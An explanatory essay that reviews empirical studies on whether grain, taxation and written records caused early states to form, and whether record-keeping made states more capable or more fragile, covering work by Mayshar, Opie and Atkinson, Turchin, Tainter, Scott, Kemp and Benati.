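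Now suppose the village grows cassava, a root that farmers can dig up at any time of year but that rots soon afterwards. It is also bulky, since roots and tubers are about 70 percent water. The village may have plenty to eat, yet a distant ruler can take very little of the crop. Mayshar and colleagues call the quality that wheat has and cassava lacks "appropriability".

They also model the farmers' choice mathematically. Farmers divide their land between cereals, which both bandits and rulers can take, and tubers, which neither can. A state survives only if its taxes cover the fixed cost of keeping bandits away. Farmers will grow enough cereals to cover that cost only where cereals yield so much more than tubers that the extra food outweighs the losses. The model therefore predicts states where cereals far outyield tubers, which need not be where the land is richest.

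To test this, the economists used 1,248 societies from Murdock's Ethnographic Atlas, which ranks political hierarchy on five levels. Societies that relied mainly on cereals averaged 0.70 of a level higher than the rest. States might have caused this gap by making their subjects grow grain, so the economists also predicted each society's crop from its climate. They took the most calories per hectare that any cereal could yield there with rain-fed, low-input farming, and subtracted the most that any root or tuber could yield. Rulers do not control the climate, so a state cannot have caused this difference in potential yields.

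With crops predicted this way, growing cereals raised hierarchy by more than one level, roughly the step from a large chiefdom to a state. The potential productivity of the land made no significant difference once cereals were accounted for. Societies that lived on roots or tubers had about as much hierarchy as societies that did not farm.

The method works only if a climate favouring cereals affects hierarchy solely through the choice of crop. That may be wrong, for instance because tubers are concentrated in the tropics, where disease may have held states back. A second test addresses part of this problem by looking at changes in hierarchy over time, which permanent features of a place, such as its mountains or latitude, can't explain. After 1492, crops crossed the Atlantic in both directions, and the relative yields of cereals and tubers changed in nearly every part of the world. Using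 the territories of 159 modern countries at fifty-year intervals, Mayshar and colleagues found that hierarchy rose where the change had favoured cereals, but not where the new crops had only made the land more productive.

The evidence on taxation itself is much thinner. In a sample of only 56 societies, growing cereals raised the tax burden by about one point on a scale from 0 to 2. Mayshar and colleagues advise caution about this result and say that none of their tests identifies the mechanism. Stored grain might have led to hierarchy because villages needed someone to run a shared granary, because grain encouraged trade, or because it was worth fighting over. If the granary explanation is right, the need for accounts might be older than taxes, since someone who runs a granary has to keep track of what goes in and out.

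David Schönholzer and Pieter François propose an explanation in which the crop matters less. They measured how much more fertile each place was than its surroundings, on the theory that farmers in a rich valley surrounded by poor land can't easily leave. *The Origins of States*, a blog essay on their work, reports that states formed much more often in such places. Of the societies there that had not yet formed states, 76 percent had public works such as food stores, irrigation or roads, versus 20 percent of the comparison group. In every region with an early state, public works came before the state. *The Origins of States* suggests that the link between cereals and hierarchy may therefore be spurious, since such valleys could have produced both large food stores and states.

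### Inferring the order from a family tree

None of this shows when each society adopted taxation or writing. In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation and writing*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) tried to infer the order of adoption from how languages are related. Peoples who speak related languages usually share ancestors, so a family tree of languages can serve as a rough family tree of societies. Opie and Atkinson matched 868 societies from the Ethnographic Atlas to a tree of the world's languages. They ran the analysis over 1,000 possible trees because linguists disagree about how the oldest branches join.

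Biologists developed the method to study the traits of species. It analyses two yes-or-no traits at a time. With grain and statehood, a society can have neither, only grain, only a state, or both. It can gain or lose only one trait at a time, so there are eight possible changes, and each has a rate. Over the same short stretch of a branch, a change with a rate of 0.06 is about twice as likely as one with a rate of 0.03.

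Researchers can observe only the societies at the tips of the tree, so the software tries many sets of rates. It calculates how probable each set makes the observed pattern, allowing for every history that could have led to it, and gives more weight to sets that make the pattern more probable. It can also set a rate to zero or make several rates equal, which is why so many published values are identical.

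Opie and Atkinson then compared two versions of the model for each pair of traits. In the first, grain does not affect the rate at which states form, and statehood does not affect the rate at which societies take up grain. In the second, each can affect the other. The log Bayes factor measures how much better the second version accounts for the data. Opie and Atkinson treat a value below 2 as weak evidence, above 2 as positive, from 5 to 10 as strong, and above 10 as very strong. If states form at a positive rate where there is grain and never form without it, the model implies that grain came first.

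A state here is a society with at least three levels of authority above the local community. Writing means true writing, so a society that kept its tax accounts on knotted cords counts as having no writing. The table gives the rate at which each trait appeared with and without the other already present.

| What appeared | Other trait | Rate without it | Rate with it | Log Bayes factor for the pair |
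|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Intensive agriculture | 0.03 | 0.06 | 53.56 |
| Intensive agriculture | State | 0.05 | 0.31 | 53.56 |
| State | Grain as main crop | 0 | 0.07 | 22.59 |
| Grain as main crop | State | 0.07 | 0.12 | 22.59 |
| Taxation | Grain as main crop | 0 | 0.09 | 3.38 |
| Writing | Taxation | 0 | 0.06 | 19.90 |
| Writing | State | 0.01 | 0.15 | 48.40 |
| State | Writing | 0.02 | 0.17 | 48.40 |

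Intensive agriculture, such as irrigation or using fertiliser to shorten fallow periods, looks more like a result of states than a cause, which counts against the surplus theory. Intensive agriculture doubled the rate at which states formed, but states adopted it at six times the rate of other societies and were much less likely to abandon it.

The model gave more support to grain as a cause. In the model, states formed only among societies whose main crop was grain. Yet 14 of the 90 states with crop data had a different main crop, usually roots or tubers. If states never form without grain, all 14 must descend from grain-growing states that later changed crops. This is hard to believe, especially as most are in tropical Africa and belong to a single language family, Atlantic–Congo. When Opie and Atkinson analysed the 241 societies in that family on their own, they found no sign that grain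 and statehood had evolved together. They suggest that the environment where these societies lived may have made grain less worthwhile to grow.

States were also about nine times as likely as other societies to give up crops other than grain, as one would expect if rulers preferred crops they could tax. The direct link between grain and taxation is the weakest in the study. Tax data exist for only 83 societies. Half of the grain-growing societies among them levied regular taxes, compared with 23 percent of the others.

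### Taxes, writing and states

The evidence linking taxation to writing comes from the same 83 societies. Writing was present in 12 of the 30 that levied taxes and 5 of the 53 that did not. Under the model, writing never arose without taxation. This supports Scott's view, but the other 18 taxing societies had no writing, so many rulers evidently collected taxes without it, perhaps using tallies, cords or the memory of local chiefs.

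The five societies with writing but no taxes raise the same difficulty as the African states. According to the fitted rates, they must descend from societies that had taxes, took up writing and then stopped taxing. It seems likelier that they borrowed writing from other societies, as Kradin suggested of other exceptions in the same sample.

There are more data on writing and statehood, covering 174 societies. Writing was present in 21 of the 27 states and in 16 of the other 147 societies. States took up writing at fifteen times the rate of other societies, as one would expect if records follow from state growth. But societies with writing also became states at more than eight times the rate of societies without it, which supports the opposite view, that information technology helps states to form. Opie and Atkinson accept that writing and statehood influence each other.

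They also found that states never lost writing once they had it, and inferred that writing helps to maintain a state. But once a society has priests, merchants and schools that use a script, the script may survive whether or not the government depends on it. The result also covers only societies that remained states, so it doesn't show how often states with writing fell apart.

Opie and Atkinson warn that small samples make several results less reliable, above all those on taxation. They also tried to allow for borrowing. Many speakers of Indo-European languages have grain, states and writing, and the software could wrongly attribute this to inheritance from speakers of the ancestral language. They therefore repeated the analysis assuming that the founders of the ten largest language families had none of these traits. The log Bayes factor for taxation and writing fell from 19.90 to 9.15,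 which is still strong. For grain and taxation it fell to 2.79, and when they allowed some founders to have grown grain, it fell to 1.41, which is weak. The pattern of rates did not change.

### Can a language tree reveal causes?

*Bayesian phylogenetic analyses cannot be used to test hypotheses about the evolution…*, a critique on the preprint server SocArXiv, argues that the method cannot identify what caused states to form, and that Opie and Atkinson's conclusions are therefore unwarranted. Opie and Atkinson do not appear to have replied, but they anticipated some of the dispute in their paper. They say that their findings depend on how well a tree describes the way these traits spread, and that their model leaves out the environment and direct borrowing between societies. In defence of the method, they cite simulations in which tree methods worked despite realistic amounts of borrowing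 and did better than ordinary regression.

That defence is more convincing for some traits than for others. People usually learn farming and kinship customs from their parents, along with their language, but a king can import a script within a few years. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* (2021) advises researchers to consider whether different traits have had different histories. Writing and statehood seem especially likely to spread from neighbours, often together. A chiefdom next to a literate empire might borrow its script and also organise itself to resist its army. It would look as if writing had led to a state.

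The method also handles only two traits at once. *Trait coevolution and causal inference using generalized dynamic phylogenetic models* (2026) acknowledges that methods of this type can infer the order of events, but criticises them for limiting the number and kinds of traits they can include. Opie and Atkinson could test taxation with writing, and writing with statehood, but not all three together, so the apparent effect of taxation on writing might arise only because states bring both.

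Tree-based studies also disagree with each other about farming. Ringen, Martin and Jaeggi concluded in *Novel phylogenetic methods reveal that resource-use intensification drives the evolution of “complex” societies* that more intensive use of resources came first. Opie and Atkinson found that it mostly followed the state, so neither order is settled.

### Farming, iron and cavalry

Turchin and colleagues' 2022 study doesn't need a tree, because the Seshat databank records the same places century by century. The study covers 373 societies in 35 areas and measures three outcomes. Scale combines population, territory and the size of the largest town. Hierarchy is the average number of military, administrative and settlement levels. Government is a count of eleven features, such as full-time bureaucrats, judges and a legal code.

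The 17 possible causes came from rival theories. In functionalist theories, states grew because they solved shared problems, such as managing irrigation, trade or information. In conflict theories, they grew mainly through war between societies or exploitation within them. Other candidates included the productivity of farming, the time since farming began, population, human sacrifice and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing.

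The 2018 study treated information systems as part of complexity, but in 2022 Turchin and colleagues left them out of all three outcomes and included them as a possible cause. The variable combines 13 yes-or-no features. Four cover memory aids, nonwritten records, a script and written records, and the other nine cover kinds of text, from lists and calendars to philosophy and fiction. Complexity Science Hub's *Blossoms through time*, a visualisation based on the 2022 study, seems to include information systems in complexity again.

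The method, dynamic regression, predicts a polity's size in one century from its size in earlier centuries, the sizes of nearby polities and polities with related languages, and 17 possible causes measured a century earlier. A variable counts as a cause, in this limited sense, if it improves the prediction beyond what the polity's own past provides. Turchin and colleagues tried more than 100,000 combinations of variables and chose the best using a score that penalises unnecessary variables.

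Agriculture and military technology both helped to predict all three outcomes. Agriculture was measured by its yield per hectare and by how long it had been practised. The strongest single predictor was the spread of iron and cavalry, scored from 0 for neither to 2 for both. A broader military index of 46 weapons, kinds of armour, fortifications and transport animals improved the predictions slightly.

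Their equation for scale is

next scale = −0.24 + 1.2 × scale − 0.04 × scale² + 0.10 × yield + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron and cavalry,

plus a random error. One unit of scale is a factor of ten, so 5 stands for about 100,000 people and 6 for a million. Because of the squared term, growth slows as a polity gets larger, and its size settles at a level that depends on the other variables.

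For a place with a yield of one tonne per hectare and 3,000 years of farming but no iron or cavalry, the equation gives an eventual scale of about 4.6, or some 36,000 people, compared with 6, or a million people, if it has both. A polity covers about two-thirds of that difference in scale in four centuries. These figures are rough because the published coefficients are rounded. In the main regions of Eurasia, empires of more than three million square kilometres did appear three or four centuries after cavalry.

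The case that cavalry caused this growth is fairly good because large states did not invent cavalry. Stateless people on the steppes north of the Black and Caspian Seas learned to fight on horseback, and the practice spread from there. *Rise of the war machines* found that a polity's population, territory and government had no major effect on its military technology. World population, position on the trade routes across Eurasia, and the arrival of iron and horses mattered more. Turchin and colleagues add some cases from outside Eurasia, such as Hawaii, where one ruler used Western arms to unite the islands soon after the weapons arrived.

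### What the regression says about records

Information systems appeared in the best model for two of the three outcomes. Their effect was positive both times but not statistically significant. Models that combined farming with functionalist causes scored 23 to 63 points worse than models that combined farming with war, on a scale where a gap of 10 means that the weaker model has essentially no support.

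This result and Turchin's earlier finding that large populations tended to have better records a century later are together the best statistical evidence that information technology follows growth. Records did not clearly help to predict size.

However, the variable is a poor measure of administration, because most of its features are kinds of text, and many of those have little to do with government. Such measurement error usually makes a real effect look smaller. Records also rise so closely with a society's size that a regression has difficulty separating their effects, whereas cavalry reached similar societies at very different dates. The hundred-year steps could also miss growth that followed a new tax register within a few decades.

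The regression also doesn't directly test the thresholds model, in which records matter most for polities that have grown about as large as they can without them. An average over villages, kingdoms and empires could hide such an effect. Turchin and colleagues did allow each variable to have a curved relationship with growth, but a curved relationship doesn't let the value of writing depend on a polity's size.

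The history of warfare is also compatible with a role for records. Turchin and colleagues link the first states of more than 100,000 square kilometres, Akkad in Mesopotamia and Old Kingdom Egypt, to the spread of bronze weapons from about 3000 BCE. Both regions already had writing by then. Bronze may explain why these states grew when they did, and writing may explain how their rulers kept control of so much territory. Turchin and colleagues think that many of the factors they rejected as causes of growth probably help to sustain its results.

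The study also doesn't support every part of the taxation argument. Whether the main crop was a cereal or a root made no significant difference, and the one time this variable entered a best model, its effect was negative. Mayshar and colleagues found the opposite, as did Opie and Atkinson. The samples may explain some of the disagreement. Seshat's 35 areas probably include too few places with root crops to show much. The regression also mostly follows states that already existed, whereas Scott's argument is about how states began.

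The three main studies also disagree about how productivity affects the growth of states. Turchin and colleagues found that higher yields led to larger polities, but Mayshar and colleagues found no effect of fertile land. Both could be right, because Turchin's team estimated what farmers produced with the techniques of each period, while Mayshar's team estimated what the climate would allow. Turchin and colleagues also found signs that better government raised yields, though the effect was not very strong.

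### Order and stalled growth

The order in which size and writing appear can't by itself decide between the two views. Scott expects taxation to come before writing, and in the thresholds model, a polity also grows before it develops writing, so an early kingdom without a script is consistent with both. The order of taxes and records is more informative, because the taxation view would be supported if regular taxes came first and weakened if officials kept accounts of shared stores before anyone collected taxes. To establish that order, archaeologists would need dates precise to well under a century and a way to tell a tax receipt from a storekeeper's note, which is often difficult when the only evidence is a seal or a tally.

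Growth after that point offers a better test. If information processing limits size, growth should stall near a threshold until a polity has records. If records are mainly a consequence of taxation and war, two polities of equal size, with the same crops, weapons and neighbours, should grow at about the same rate whether or not they keep records. Researchers could test this by adding a term to the 2022 equation that lets the effect of records vary with scale. They would also need a measure that counts censuses, tax lists and khipu but not poetry.

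An ideal test would compare places that a script reached at different times for reasons unrelated to their own strength, as happened with horses. Such cases are hard to find because scripts usually travelled with merchants, missionaries or armies, which could also have changed a state in other ways.

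## The view that information systems can make states more fragile

A tax register that helps a state grow can later weaken it. Someone has to pay the clerks, taxpayers may leave or rebel, and the people who control the records may use them to dominate everyone else. Three theories of collapse each examine one of these problems. None is mainly about records, so a reader has to separate the effects of record-keeping from those of armies, crops and inequality.

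### Falling returns on administration

In *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies*, a selection from his 1988 book, the anthropologist Joseph Tainter starts from the idea that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They form armies to deal with raids, and when harvests are poor they build irrigation works and appoint people to manage them. All of this takes energy, which before fossil fuels came mostly from human labour, so a more complex society needs more energy per person. People also tend to try the most effective and least demanding solutions first, so later ones take more energy and achieve less.

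Tainter calls the extra benefit from one more unit of spending the marginal return. Suppose a kingdom spends 10,000 tonnes of grain a year on each layer of officials. The benefit is the grain those officials save from raiders, floods and thieves. Figures in the table are in thousands of tonnes.

| Layers of officials | Total cost | Total benefit | Benefit added by the last layer | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
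| 1 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 55 | 15 | 25 |
| 4 | 40 | 63 | 8 | 23 |
| 5 | 50 | 65 | 2 | 15 |
| 6 | 60 | 55 | −10 | −5 |

Total benefit rises steeply at first, then more slowly after the second layer, and peaks at the fifth. It then falls because taxes are so heavy that farmers produce less. With six layers, the kingdom gets the same benefit as with three, at twice the cost.

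The last column shows why this could make a state fragile. If a drought destroys 18,000 tonnes of grain, a kingdom with three or four layers can cover the loss with one year's surplus, but a kingdom with five can't, even though its officials protect the most grain in total of any kingdom in the table.

Tainter thinks a ruler can rarely stop at three layers, because new problems keep arriving and the state has to spend more on each one just to stay where it is. It also rarely abolishes an office. Eventually it has no reserves left for a major drought or invasion. Meanwhile, provinces and villages get less and less for their taxes, and some decide they would do better on their own. The state then has to spend still more to win them over or force them to stay.

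Tainter believes that the need to process information is probably one of the reasons complex societies arose, and he cites Johnson's work on scalar stress. His own data on information cover research, education and communications, all in industrial countries. In the United States, the number of scientists, engineers and technicians grew between 1900 and 1954, while patents per person in these jobs fell sharply. The economist Fritz Machlup, who compiled these figures, attributed most of the decline to military research, which seldom produces patents. Tainter replied that the decline began long before the Second World War. In a Soviet study of 1924, each of the first two years of schooling raised a worker's skill by 14.5 percent, the third by 8 percent, and each of the next three by 4 or 5 percent. For communications, Tainter had data only on costs. Telephone revenues grew from 0.03 percent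 of American national product in 1880 to 1.73 percent in 1958, but he admits he could not show that the returns had fallen.

His figures on the British navy are more relevant to state record-keeping. Between 1914 and 1967, the number of officers and sailors fell from 125,000 to 83,900, while the number of Admiralty officials rose from 4,366 to 33,574. This shows a rising cost, but not what the officials achieved, and a navy with radar and submarines may need more officials. Returns can evidently fall for decades without bringing down a state, since neither Britain nor the United States collapsed, and Tainter did not suggest that either was about to.

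Tainter acknowledges that no ancient society that collapsed left accounts detailed enough to plot its curve of returns, so he examines whether his theory fits what happened to the Western Roman Empire, the Maya and Chaco Canyon. Chaco had no writing, so if he is right about it, a society can run into falling returns without a bureaucracy that keeps written records.

Rome is the most useful of the three cases for a question about records. Diocletian, who became emperor in 284 CE, split the provinces into smaller ones and may have doubled the number of officials. By the fifth century there were more than 30,000 civil servants, although the growth of the army cost much more. Diocletian's tax system was also rigid. Land was taxed whether or not anyone farmed it, and the poll tax was based on the original count of people, even if some had since died or left. Their neighbours had to make up the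 difference. This information system probably did weaken the state, but mainly because its records were out of date.

The Eastern Empire inherited the same kind of administration and lasted almost another thousand years. Tainter attributes this to its greater wealth and much shorter northern frontier. His explanation is plausible, but it implies that the danger lay in the cost of government relative to wealth rather than in the amount of record-keeping.

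The theory would be doubtful if states often collapsed while each new tax still paid for as much protection as the last, or if states with falling returns withstood shocks as well as other states. Both are hard to check. Tainter writes that if Germanic tribes had not toppled Rome, Arabs, Mongols or Turks would have done so later, but this prediction can't fail because it has no time limit. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* also notes that Tainter uses "complexity" loosely, to cover everything from farming and fuel extraction to scientific research, which is so broad that one can nearly always find something whose returns are falling.

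### Taxation, flight and revolt

Tainter argues that an administration becomes dangerous when it achieves too little for its cost. In *Against the Grain*, Scott worries more about administrations that work well, because their subjects bear the burden of that success. Elizabeth Yale (2026), in a short history of archives, describes early writing as an external memory that let rulers track production and trade and levy taxes year after year. Such records allow a ruler to pursue a household for taxes it failed to pay three harvests ago.

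In the first few thousand years of states, people could often leave a ruler who took too much, because land outside any state's control was never far away (gcallah, *Review of Against the Grain*). Some states put up barriers to keep people in, and Scott counts the Great Wall of China among them. Others captured slaves in war, which replaced lost workers. According to Big Think, this also meant rulers didn't have to demand so much labour from their own subjects that those subjects fled or rebelled. *Is Government a Protection Racket?*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes constant desertions and occasional revolts.

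The blog inkdroid (2018) quotes the passage in which Scott connects revolt most directly with records. Scott writes that peasants associated paper documents so firmly with their oppression that they began many rebellions by burning the local records office, assuming that "blinding the state might end their woes". This is good evidence of what the rebels blamed, but weaker evidence that better records cause more revolts, since people rebelling against a tax would probably attack the tax office however good its records were.

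Tainter doubts that excessive taxation alone can destroy a state. In his view, peasants can seldom act effectively without allies in other classes, such as merchants or nobles, and those without allies usually revolt repeatedly. Peasants can also weaken a state by ceasing to care what happens to it. He notes that overtaxed peasants in the later Roman and Byzantine empires put up little resistance to the invaders who eventually overthrew those empires. In such cases, heavy taxation does its damage when an enemy arrives, so the damage would not show up in a count of revolts.

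Dependence on grain is a separate risk. A state that draws most of its revenue from one or two crops can lose its income and its soldiers' rations in the same bad season, while families who also fish, hunt and dig roots have other food. Opie and Atkinson found that states were much more likely than other societies to abandon crops other than grain, which suggests that rulers may have increased this risk. Officials may not even notice what they are destroying. Reason's *Statist Just-So Stories* describes Scott's long-held belief that states can never fully monitor their subjects because so much useful knowledge is local and unwritten. For instance, a register of wheat fields would leave out the marsh that feeds the village when the wheat fails.

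However, Scott himself gives records only a small role in the fall of early states. *Scott on the Fragility of Early States* (Callahan, 2018) quotes him on three weaknesses that states created for themselves. Crowding people and animals together spread disease, cutting down forests upstream caused floods and silt, and irrigation left salt in the soil. His chapter on the subject adds war and the exploitation of the state's core population. Of all these causes, only exploitation has much to do with records. He also accepts that outside causes such as drought may matter more overall.

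He also does not think the end of a state was necessarily a disaster. A fairly robust society can have a fragile state. Callahan (2018), in *The "collapse" of early states*, quotes him as saying that a state's end need not mean a smaller population or worse health, and that a culture often survived in a less centralised form.

If Scott's mechanism is important, flight and revolt should have been more common in states that registered households closely than in otherwise similar states that did not, and the difference should be largest where empty land was nearby. Fewer revolts under close registration would count against him. This could happen if officials who knew how bad a harvest had been reduced the tax. The mechanism requires rulers to need their subjects' labour, so it would weaken under a government that could manage with far fewer farmers, clerks and soldiers.

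### Domination and inequality

Luke Kemp’s *Goliath’s Curse* (2025) extends an argument similar to Scott’s to all of history since the first settlements. Kemp, a researcher on existential risk, dislikes the word "civilization" and prefers "Goliath", meaning a set of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. *Humanity’s Endgame*, Wismayer’s profile of Kemp, lists the three conditions that Kemp thinks produce a Goliath: resources that people can easily see, store and steal; weapons that a few can monopolise; and land that is hard to leave. Once a Goliath exists, its leaders compete for status and take more and more from everyone else. Inequality weakens the society until a shock such as a rebellion or drought brings it down.

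Kemp treats control of information as one of four forms of power, along with control of decisions, resources and violence. He associates information control with bureaucracies, priesthoods and large technology companies. He describes early writing as a tool of government, used for taxes, administration and propaganda, and remarks that "the first writer was probably an accountant". Until the printing press, most scribes worked for rulers and the richest families.

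But Kemp does not think that domination depends on writing. He notes that neither Cahokia nor the Inka had writing (he does not count khipu), and he told Wismayer that the common feature of his cases was rule by people able to inflict violence. Writing is a tool that makes control more systematic.

Wismayer reports that Kemp also counts data among the resources the powerful can now loot, and thinks mass surveillance has made it harder than ever to escape from a state. Kemp also fears a "Silicon Goliath", in which algorithmic systems crush democracy and freedom. It is not obvious that such a state would be fragile. Surveillance might deepen the inequality he blames for collapse, but it could also prevent the desertions and rebellions that once brought rulers down.

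The book draws on many more societies than Tainter's three detailed cases. Kemp examines dozens of collapses, using Seshat and his own dataset of more than 300 states from the past 5,000 years, called Mortality of States (MOROS). The evidence on inequality that Wismayer describes comes mostly from individual sites. At Çatalhöyük, a very large early settlement in what is now Turkey, people lived in houses of similar size for about a thousand years. Then a standard measure of inequality doubled within three centuries, and a few centuries later the site was empty. This happened thousands of years before anyone could write, so it supports Kemp's view of inequality but isn't evidence about the effects of record-keeping.

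Wismayer reports that reviewers have praised the book. His own profile is sympathetic, though he told Kemp that his proposed remedies, such as citizens' juries and a limit on personal wealth, were starting to sound like a "Rousseauvian fever-dream". Sabin Roman made a more serious objection to theories of this kind before the book came out. In *Theories and Models* (2023), a survey of explanations for collapse, he argues that class conflict and mismanagement by elites exist in every society all the time, so they can't by themselves explain why a society fell when it did. On his account, a historian who picks out the conflict just before the end is cherry-picking.

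Kemp's partial answer is that inequality rose before most collapses and a shock then determined the date. To establish this, he would also need to know how often inequality rose just as much without a collapse. Archaeologists infer inequality from differences in houses, graves and monuments, but these differences could also grow in a society that was simply getting richer. Existential Crunch, a running review of research on collapse, reports that scholars now generally consider single-cause explanations too simple. It presents the main theories as compatible, since each may describe a different way societies gain or lose resilience.

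Kemp's theory would look wrong if very unequal states survived droughts and invasions as often as more equal ones. The theory also suggests that, if information does harm by concentrating power, states where only officials could read the registers should have been more fragile than equally well-documented states where farmers and merchants could read and challenge them. Kemp does not appear to have tested this prediction.

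### Records in a crisis

Records can also help a state survive the shocks that are supposed to destroy it. When a harvest fails, a ruler who knows how much grain is in each storehouse can send it where people are hungry, which is presumably one reason the Inka recorded their stores of maize and potatoes on khipu. Sabin Roman observes that administrations often develop to deal with shortages, so a shortage may well make a society more complex instead of breaking it up.

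Tainter agrees with much of this. He says a complex society can prepare for local crop failures, border conflicts and unrest because they recur. In *Complexity, problem-solving, sustainability and resilience* (2014), he calls complexity a "powerful problem-solving tool" and argues that a resilient society needs spare capacity for solving problems. An archive of past floods and a staff who know how to use it would be part of that capacity, even if they seem wasteful in a decade without floods.

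Written law and credit can help in similar ways. A deed can settle who owns a field after the witnesses have died or fled, and recording debts lets a farmer borrow seed against the next harvest. But these benefits don't reach everyone, and officials who have good records of where food is stored may still not share it. In Tainter's account of the later Roman Empire, peasants borrowed after raids and bad harvests, and many eventually lost their land to their creditors. During famines, farmers went hungry first and crowded into cities that held stores of grain.

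An expensive administration may also be worth what it costs. In the example of the kingdom, the third layer of officials adds less than the second but still more than it costs, so falling returns are not by themselves a reason to stop. Tainter thinks that Diocletian's reforms, for example, placed a crushing burden on taxpayers but also kept the Roman empire alive after fifty years of civil war and invasion. The last emperor in the West lost his throne in 476, almost two centuries after Diocletian came to power. Someone who studied only the fifth century would see a bureaucracy that the empire could not afford, and would miss that the empire might have collapsed in the third century without it.

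All of these mechanisms could operate in the same state at once. A new land survey might increase the grain a state collects and also drive some farmers into the hills. Individual histories can show that each effect is possible, but not which is usually larger, because an author who chooses states that fell will mostly find harms. Answering that question requires data on survival that include states that survived similar shocks. The comparison would also have to separate the effect of record-keeping from that of size, since large states had more clerks but also longer borders and more enemies.

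## Whether better records made states more capable

Good records may make a government more capable, or a government may keep good records because it was already capable. A ruler who can organise a census can probably also build roads and collect taxes, so a simple comparison of states with and without a census would overstate the effect of the census. Economists call this problem endogeneity. It arises when the supposed effect helps to produce the supposed cause, or when something else, such as a run of good harvests, produces both.

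No one has randomly assigned scripts or land registers to states. The studies closest to a causal test follow places that adopted a kind of record at different times, or look for an event that suddenly gave a government more information. Such studies are rare for ancient states.

### Writing in early Mesopotamia

In *Writing and the State*, Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan (2024) studied 32 polities in northern and southern Mesopotamia and western Iran between 3500 and 2900 BCE, coding the archaeological finds at each for every fifty years. Writing began around 3300 BCE at Uruk, then the region's largest city, so the data cover the periods before and after. They chose sites with long occupation and systematic excavation, and plan to expand the sample to about 70.

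Benati and colleagues define writing more loosely than Seshat does. They begin "true writing" with the proto-cuneiform accounts, which Seshat's rule about connected sentences, read strictly, would exclude. Officials across the region had long kept simpler records. They sealed tokens inside clay balls, then pressed tokens into the outside of the balls, and eventually flattened the clay into tablets that showed a number and a sign for the goods. Benati and colleagues call these tablets proto-writing. Such a tablet gives the quantity of one thing, whereas a written one can list workers and supplies and combine many transactions.

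The study therefore tests what full accounts added to simple ones, but not whether a state needs records at all. This distinction is a useful precaution because historians may overrate writing. Maiocchi (2025) argues in *A Critical Examination of the Current Paradigms on the Origin of Writing* that the prestige of writing today has led them to exaggerate its importance as a mark of ancient civilisation.

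Because direct figures on early government are scarce, Benati and colleagues infer state capacity from archaeological remains. Large buildings with traces of administrative or collective activity suggest that someone could gather labour and materials. Seals carved with scenes of farming, storage or captives suggest that officials supervised other people's work. Depictions of a bearded figure in a net skirt and a shepherd's cap, whom archaeologists call the priest-king, suggest a further level at the top of the hierarchy. The researchers treat fortifications and metal weapons as signs of the ability to defend and attack.

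The method compares each polity with its own past. Suppose 20 percent of the polities in one group have a government building before they adopt writing and 60 percent have one afterwards. In a group that never adopts writing, the share rises from 20 to 30 percent over the same years. The adopters gained 40 points and the others gained 10, so the estimated effect of writing is 30 points. Comparing a polity with itself removes the effect of anything permanent, such as a good river crossing. Subtracting the other group's change removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole region equally.

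The table shows the results, first with controls for temperature and rainfall, then with additional controls for factors that might have led a polity to adopt writing, including rule by a religious elite.

| Evidence at the site | Kind of capacity | Link with true writing | Link with the further controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government buildings | Infrastructural | Positive | Disappears |
| Size of the largest building | Infrastructural and fiscal | Positive | Disappears |
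| Images of a priest-king | Administrative | Positive | Disappears |
| Seals with scenes of authority or administration | Administrative | Positive | Remains |
| Fortifications | Defensive | None | None |
| Metal weapons | Offensive | None | None |

When the researchers controlled only for climate, polities that adopted writing had more and larger government buildings and more signs of a bureaucracy with several levels. The results were similar when they looked for effects fifty years after adoption, which allowed time for large buildings to be built.

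Walls and weapons were instead associated with proto-writing. A town could apparently organise its defence with tokens and simple tablets. This fits the view that war shaped states before they had elaborate records. However, Benati and colleagues suggest that some early walls kept out floods and wild animals, and that weapons may have displayed a chief's rank.

### A drying climate

Changes in climate weaken the comparison between north and south. *Writing and the Early State* (Carugati and Benati, 2024), an earlier study of fifteen northern and fifteen southern states, acknowledges that these changes stunted the northern cities, which depended on rain, while turning southern marshes into good farmland. Writing spread in the south, where conditions for farming were improving, but not in the north.

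The northern decline can distort the estimate even if the southern cities did not change. Suppose there are two groups of polities, and 40 percent of each group have government buildings. One group adopts writing and stays at 40 percent. The other suffers a drought, its towns shrink, and its share falls to 10 percent. The estimated effect of writing would be a gain of 30 points, even though the share in the group that adopted it did not rise. After about 3200 BCE, many northern towns did shrink dramatically, and villages with few signs of an elite replaced them. Controls for temperature and rainfall solve part of this problem, but the same drop in rainfall could ruin a northern wheat farmer and help a southern one draining a marsh. Carugati and Benati therefore proposed comparing southern states with one another as well.

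Iran may bias the result in the opposite direction. Towns there adopted Proto-Elamite, a separate script inspired by Uruk's, to keep detailed accounts of workers, animals and goods. Benati and colleagues define true writing as proto-cuneiform, which seems to exclude Proto-Elamite. If they coded these towns as places without writing, some polities in the comparison group had both large buildings and written accounts, and the study would understate the effect of writing. The Inka raise a similar difficulty in the Seshat data.

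Part of the pattern could also come from where archaeologists dig. They are likely to find both halls and tablets if they excavate a city's monumental centre, but may find neither if they excavate its houses.

### Why temple cities adopted writing

Once writing existed, local elites decided whether to adopt it, and Benati and colleagues examined which ones did. They found that the main predictor of adoption was rule by a religious elite. Neither a polity's size nor its distance from Uruk predicted adoption well, though one might expect larger cities to need written accounts more and cities near Uruk to learn of them sooner. Uruk's own size may still help to explain why writing began there.

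Their explanation draws on an argument about China and Europe by the economists Avner Greif and Guido Tabellini. Members of a clan can hold each other to their obligations through kinship and reputation. Unrelated people need formal rules, which are harder to set up but can cover far more people. In northern Mesopotamia, leaders relied on relatives and on wealth from long-distance trade. In the south, temples organised large numbers of unrelated workers and had to track what each one owed and received. Early accounts from the south sort labourers by sex and age, using the same methods scribes used for livestock.

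Most of writing's apparent effects disappeared once the researchers controlled for religious rule and the other possible drivers of adoption. They suggest that religious authorities may have led polities to adopt writing, which then raised capacity. This is plausible, but the regression doesn't quite support it. If writing itself made the difference, temple cities with writing should have built more than temple cities without it, so the effect should have remained after controlling for religious rule. The result fits better with temples having their own reasons both to employ scribes and to build large halls. It is also possible that almost every temple city adopted writing and almost no other city did, in which case a sample of 32 polities would contain too few exceptions to separate the effect of writing from that of religious rule.

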